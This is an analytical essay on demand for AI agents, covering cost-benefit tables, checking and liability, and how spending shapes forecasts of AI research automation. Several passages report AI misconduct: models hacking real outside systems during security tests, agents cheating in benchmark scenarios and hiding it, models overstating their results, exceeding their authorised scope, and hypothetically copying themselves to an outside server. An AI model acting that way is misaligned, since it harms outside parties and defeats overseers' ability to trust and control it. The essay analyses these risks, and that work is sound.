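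Some buyers will pay more even on small jobs. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Bien had Ergo and Opus each turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between 21 and 35 cents and Opus cost $1.04. Opus found more working links and asked before including a personal detail about the guest, while Ergo included it without asking. Bien judged these advantages worth three to five times the cost. But the difference in cost was at most 83 cents, less than the cost of a minute of most professionals' time.

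### When a stronger agent is worth ten times the price

Suppose a strong agent always costs ten times as much as a cheap one. A company could use either to write a monthly sales report or to review documents before it buys another firm. In both cases, the person who checks the result misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the company extra. The last two rows show the value of delegation given earlier minus this expected loss.

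| | Sales report | Document review |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved by a success | $240 | $8,000 |
| Success rate, cheap agent | 90% | 60% |
| Success rate, strong agent | 98% | 90% |
| Cost of checking | $20 | $2,000 |
| Cost of a missed failure | $100 | $50,000 |
| Cost of running the cheap agent | $5 | $50 |
| Cost of running the strong agent | $50 | $500 |
| **Average gain, cheap agent** | **$190** | **$750** |
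| **Average gain, strong agent** | **$165** | **$4,200** |

The strong agent isn't worth its price on the report but is easily worth it on the review. There the company would pay up to $3,950 for it, 79 times the cheap agent's price. If the cheap agent's success rate on the review rose to 88%, its average gain would be $4,390 and the company would switch to it. Developers of cheap models can therefore end the demand for a strong agent without matching its performance.

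Checking costs the same for both agents here, so it affects whether to use an agent at all, but not which one is better. If checking the review cost $5,000, the cheap agent would lose money and the strong one would still gain $1,200. At $7,000, both would lose money.

The cost of a missed failure has a similar effect. When it is below about $69,000, using either agent is better than using none. Between $69,000 and $470,000, only the strong agent is worth using, and above $470,000 neither is. As the stakes rise, buyers become willing to pay much more for capability, up to the point where they stop delegating.

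### Human time for checking

The time needed to check work limits how much a company can delegate, even if agents cost nothing. If a manager can spend 30 hours a week on checking, and a ten-hour task takes three hours to check, the manager can approve ten tasks a week, or 100 hours of work. An agent that can do 40-hour tasks raises this limit only if each takes less than 12 hours to check. At six hours each, the limit doubles to 200 hours of work a week.

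There is some evidence that this is already happening in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output and 46% spend more than a quarter.

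The backlog is weaker evidence about human checking than it seems. A hypothesis about a protein may be waiting for laboratory equipment rather than a person's attention, and 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Checking takes a quarter of the saved time, which still leaves more than five hours a week. But a scientist with more ideas than the laboratory can test has little use for an agent that produces ideas faster, and might pay well for one that picks the ideas most worth testing.

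More expert work seems to need more supervision. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. If the same is true of agents, checking will take the most time on the difficult work that buyers would otherwise pay the most for.

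AI can do some of the checking. Cursor had several agents review the same code, each with different information. Lin found that together they caught more problems than any one of them did, and that the review cost much less than the work being reviewed. Bun's existing tests also let agents do much of the early checking in its rewrite, according to an excerpt that Willison (2026) published. AI checking should raise the limit in programming well before it does in laboratory science, where someone has to run the experiment.

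### Liability for mistakes

Even an agent that makes fewer mistakes than a person can be harder to rely on, because someone has to answer for the mistakes. A law firm that misses a risk in a deal usually can't pass the loss to the company that trained the model, since software contracts commonly limit what the seller owes. The firm will probably want a lawyer to check and sign the work even if the agent is right 99.9% of the time. The improvement that let the company with the invoices stop checking would save the law firm much less.

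Liability can also raise demand for strong agents. In the document review, if a missed failure costs between $69,000 and $470,000, the strong agent is still worth using but the cheap one is not. Sellers or insurers could extend that range by agreeing to cover losses. If an insurer charged $1,000 per review to cover losses above $50,000, the company would still gain $3,200 from using the strong agent, however much a missed failure cost. An insurer would offer such terms only if it could estimate how often the agent fails, which is hard when developers replace their models every few months.

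### How many long tasks there are

Companies may also run out of long tasks worth delegating. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents used in business took at most ten steps before a person intervened. That could mean most business tasks are short, but it could equally mean companies didn't trust those agents, which are now a year old, with longer ones.

Counting tasks understates the market for long ones. Suppose a firm has 1,000 jobs a year that each take a day, 100 that take two weeks and five that take six months. An agent that can also handle the six-month jobs can do only five more tasks, but those five take about 625 working days, compared with 1,000 for each of the other groups. The firm may not need a more autonomous model for them, though, if it can split them into short pieces as Cursor did.

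Some large jobs also come only once. GitHub won't need to move the same software to Rust again next year. But cheaper agents make new jobs worthwhile. According to the excerpt that Willison published, coding agents have changed the calculation behind the old advice never to rewrite a large program from scratch. Nobody could have predicted how many rewrites companies would want in 2026 by counting the ones they did in 2024.

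Most jobs don't come with an 835-page manual, either. Lin expects "the right description of intent" to be scarce in software engineering, and a company that needs three months to describe a job may gain little by delegating it. A model that could work out what the customer wanted from a short request would make many more jobs worth delegating. Harvey's tasks test this ability, since their instructions average about 50 words and the agent has to find the other details in the client's files. Agents still fail most of these tasks, so customers would probably pay for a model that did such work better.

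## What each outcome would mean for forecasts of AI risk

Most forecasts of AI risk depend on what customers will pay, though they rarely mention customers. The simplest ones assume that a trend will continue, such as the doubling of time horizons about every four months. But that trend formed while developers were spending several times more on training each year, and it may not last if that spending stops growing.

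Some forecasters account for demand explicitly. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue. It comes from the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output, around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level around 2038. The group gives this method some weight but prefers to forecast capabilities directly, which makes the assumption about demand harder to see.

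### Where spending enters the AI Futures Model

The group's main model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters pick the time horizon they think an automated coder would need and work out when models will reach it. They tie time horizons to effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Effective compute grows as developers buy chips, hire researchers and get more help from AI. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researchers at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself until it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

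A fall in investment would slow the first two stages, because developers would have fewer chips for training and experiments. The group lists investment among the limits that could slow the trend. In December 2025 it lowered its projections of a leading developer's computing power and staff, and this change alone made its forecast date for superhuman coding about a year later.

In the third stage, the effect of a cut depends on whether better research taste can make up for a shortage of chips. In 38% of the group's simulations, AI would improve itself faster and faster even with a fixed supply of chips. In the median simulation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving, so a spending cut would matter a great deal.

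*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added revenue as one of three ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. The forecasters found that the leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Saturated demand would break this relationship. Suppose capability rises 15 points in a year but revenue only doubles, because most customers are satisfied. Anyone inferring capability from revenue would estimate a gain of 4.5 points and predict a later arrival for the automated coder, even though the technology hadn't slowed. The forecasters acknowledge that revenue depends on more than capability, and they give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

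They also say that their forecasts assume AI will advance as fast as technically feasible. They assume this mainly to set aside government intervention, but it also conflicts with the slowdown view, in which developers could train a stronger model but choose not to because nobody would pay for it. A reader who finds that view plausible would have to add a delay to the published dates.

### METR's simpler model on a smaller budget

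METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, which makes it much easier to see what a smaller budget would do. Its creator, Thomas Kwa, uses this equation for the speed at which AI software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so once AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponent β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

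The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing, respectively, contribute to progress. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ is about 0.69. Ten times as much labour then makes progress 1.6 times as fast, while ten times as much computing makes it 4.9 times as fast.

METR assumes that computing grows 2.6-fold and research staff double each year until 2029, and that both grow more slowly afterwards. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The table shows rough dates under smaller budgets, calculated from the equation with each parameter at its midpoint. A flat budget means no new staff but 1.49 times as much computing each year, because chips keep getting cheaper.

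| Computing and staff | When AI can do 99% of AI research |
|---|---|
| METR's assumptions | Start of 2033 |
| Flat budget from January 2029 | 2035 |
| Flat budget from January 2027 | 2038 |
| No growth in either from January 2027 | Much later (84% by 2037) |

The differences between rows are more informative than the dates. Weak demand would delay automation by about five years if it flattened budgets immediately, but by about two if developers could use their cash and contracts to postpone that until 2029. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model puts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa's wall combines slower growth in computing and labour with a lack of technical breakthroughs. In this calculation, flat budgets from 2027 would be enough on their own to delay such researchers until 2036 or later.

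Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* studies a case in which investment matters much less. It holds computing constant and assumes that AI has already automated AI research. Better software then supplies more research labour, which improves the software again. If this loop is strong enough, a cut in spending wouldn't stop it. In METR's model, people always have to do the last few tasks, which limits the loop. The crux is whether a huge supply of automated researchers could make do with few experiments, which is unknown because no such supply has existed.

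Some recent evidence suggests that AI can speed up research without a matching increase in computing. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR concluded that changes in the growth of training computation couldn't explain why progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. But the public version of the assessment omits the evidence on training computation, and the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

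Largely because of that assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). If they are right, a plateau in demand would probably come too late to matter, since the leading developers could keep training for two or three years without growing revenue. Naam thinks progress will be much slower, partly because the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. Slower progress would give customers more time to influence what happens.

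### A forecast that was out of date in a month

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a reason for caution about adjusting a trend for weak demand. In January, the trend since 2019 implied that the best time horizon would be a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. With ten months of the year left, 24 hours no longer looked plausible, and in March Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she would guess more than 100 hours.

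That guess may have been too high. METR's November figures put the best public models at about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of the original forecast, though the comparison is loose because the newer tasks are more open-ended. Cotra had also given a good reason why horizons might rise sharply. People can usually divide a month-long project into shorter pieces, so an agent that could reliably do two-week tasks might manage much larger projects by splitting them up.

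Other forecasters have repeatedly revised their dates, both later and earlier. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its date for full coding automation back by three to five years. By April 2026, one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly raises the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

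Cotra had years of measurements to work from and still made a large error. A forecaster who adds two years for saturated demand has no comparable data. It would be sensible to publish the forecast with and without the adjustment, so that readers can use the unadjusted version if spending keeps growing.

### How long until month-long tasks?

How much a slowdown delays a milestone depends partly on how far away the milestone is. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings from a 12-hour horizon (12 × 2^3.8 ≈ 167). The table gives the wait from three starting points: METR's newest estimate of about 40 hours, the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 in February, and the roughly three hours suggested by the success rates OpenAI reports on its own research tasks.

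| Doubling time | From 40 hours | From 12 hours | From 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days (newest estimate) | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 9 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 13 months | 24 months | 37 months |
| 365 days | 25 months | 46 months | 70 months |

By the earlier estimate, a flat training budget would lengthen the doubling time from 110 days to about 200, close to the third row. Models would then reach month-long tasks about six months later if the best models' horizon is 40 hours today, but about 16 months later if it is three hours. Disagreement about today's horizon therefore matters about as much as disagreement about demand. ErnestScribbler thought horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move these dates by about four months at the fastest rate and 14 months at the slowest.

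An agent with a 167-hour horizon might not be able to replace an employee for a month, because it would succeed at tasks of that length only about half the time. METR also compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the company, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators can't stop them. Succeeding half the time would be enough to worry about this, because an agent trying to copy itself to an outside server might need to succeed only once.

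### If the frontier slows

A slowdown would give researchers more time to study each generation of models before a stronger one arrived. This is probably the best of the three outcomes for reducing the risk of loss of control, provided that somebody pays for the research. However, a developer with disappointing revenue might cut its safety team before its sales team.

Kokotajlo suspects that the final stage of progress would be faster if it came later, because more computing power would have accumulated by then. A slowdown caused by weak demand should reduce this danger, since developers who can't sell more AI will eventually buy fewer chips. A pause imposed by law while companies kept building data centers would be riskier in this respect.

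Slower progress at the frontier does less to prevent misuse, meaning people using AI to do harm. It delays only capabilities that no model has yet, while existing ones would keep getting cheaper. If the computation they require keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years and less than $2 million in four, even if chips didn't get cheaper. Many more groups could then afford to train one, and some would release the weights. Anthropic can restrict what Fable 5.2 does in biology because customers reach the model through Anthropic, but it couldn't restrict an equally capable model that people run on their own computers.

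A slower frontier would also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that put Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, about seven months behind the leaders. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that gap is about eight points. If the frontier slowed to 8 points a year and the Chinese developers stayed at 14, they would catch up in about 16 months. They would probably slow as they got closer, because they learn partly from the leaders' models. Still, a software company that now has several months to fix the security flaws found by a new frontier model might have only a few weeks before attackers had an open model just as good at finding them.

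Buyers whose demand is saturated see no reason to pay for the best model. They would buy a cheap one instead, often with open weights, and their money would help fund the next cheap model.

### If developers turn to agents

If developers invest in agents, risk could rise while scores on general benchmarks barely change. The agent in the earlier example makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs half of them. If further training taught it to repair 95%, its time horizon would be ten times as long, but it would still score 99% on a test of single questions. A regulator who relied on such tests, or on the amount of computation used in training, could miss this increase in autonomy.

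More use also means more accidents, even if the agents don't change. If one in ten million agent tasks causes serious damage, there will be a serious accident about every ten days when companies run a million tasks a day, and about every day when they run ten million. A safer model may not reverse this, because customers check less and delegate more when they trust an agent. If the accident rate halves and use triples, accidents rise by 50%. Many of these tasks would also run on the same few models, so one flaw could cause failures at thousands of companies in the same week.

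Agents have already caused incidents that a chatbot could not have. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions. Because these incidents happened during testing, a developer that trains and tests more agents adds to the risk before it sells any of them.

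The shift to cheap agents may increase the risk. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The two most expensive models cheated least, GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of fast, cheap models, cheated most, in 62.8%. But Flash is from an older generation than Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, so its age may explain the result as much as its price does. Grok 4.7, from another developer, cheated in 50.9%. A fairer test would compare price tiers within one developer's current range.

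If cheap models turn out to cheat more, arrangements like Cursor's, with an expensive planner and cheap workers, give most of the actions to the less trustworthy models. The planner or an automatic test might catch much of the cheating in code. Cheating would be harder to catch in a market report, where no automatic test would detect a figure that a worker invented.

Redirection matters most for AI that speeds up AI research, because developers would be building the agents this requires. It is unclear how close those agents are to working without people. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better,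 but they already had information about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed doesn't contradict this. A researcher whose agents write the code and run the experiments can test many more ideas, even if the agents have no good ideas of their own. The present speed-up may therefore depend on human judgment. If so, adding more agents would bring diminishing gains until models got better at choosing what to try. Paying customers probably won't do much to fix that weakness, because few of them need an agent to invent training methods, so developers would have to fund the work for their own benefit.

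### If demand keeps growing

Under the no-plateau view, the forecasts' assumptions about spending still hold. This is the worst case for loss of control, because developers could afford to improve both general capability and autonomy, and researchers would have the least time to understand each new model. AI would also speed up AI research soonest, with plenty of computing power for experiments. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further.

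Strong demand does create some obstacles to AI progress. Leicht points out that if an agent can stay on task for twice as long and customers use it twice as often, it needs four times as much computing. That leaves fewer chips for training, and developers can't quickly buy more, because the supply in any year depends largely on decisions made a few years earlier. Leicht also expects rapid deployment to frighten people and put some of them out of work, which would increase political pressure to slow AI down. This pressure could limit progress, but only after agents had spread widely enough to cause trouble.

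A frontier that keeps advancing has mixed effects on the risk of misuse. It creates dangerous capabilities sooner, but it also stays further ahead of open models, which gives developers longer to restrict each capability and defenders longer to use it first. This advantage depends on developers keeping their models secure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

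### Will buyers pay for safety?

The risks of redirection might be smaller if the customers who pay for autonomous work insist on agents they can trust. A company won't give an agent access to its bank account if the agent ignores instructions. Developers that want to sell agents for long tasks therefore have a commercial reason to make them stay within their limits, which is also a large part of what safety researchers want.

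OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already advertises the model as the company's most aligned and tells customers they can delegate to it with greater confidence. After a real incident, OpenAI designed a test of whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but the improvement is large, and the company plausibly worked on it because it wants to sell agents.

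Buyers will pay only for safety that benefits them, though. Suppose that on each task, a careless agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $50,000 of damage to a stranger's computer system, an average loss of $50. A careful agent would avoid the damage but costs $20 more per task. Using it would save $30 per task overall, but the buyer would pay $20 more, so they will choose the careless one. If the law made the buyer pay even half of the damage, the careful agent would be cheaper for them. The outside organisations that Anthropic's models broke into weren't customers for those tests and had no say in how careful the models were.

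Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so it has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond what it can pay. Such harms may also be so rare that no buyer ever sees evidence of the risk.

Buyers can reward only the behaviour they see. An agent that cheats without getting caught finishes more tasks and looks more reliable than one that admits it failed. If developers train agents on customers' approval, some of that training may teach the agents to hide their cheating. Better monitoring would help, and companies have some reason to pay for it because undetected errors cost them money.

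Demand increases the risk of misuse, because the buyer is the one who wants to do harm. A criminal looking for security flaws to exploit will pay for a reliable agent that carries out long tasks without objecting. Honest customers may favour some of the same qualities, especially security researchers who are tired of models refusing legitimate work.
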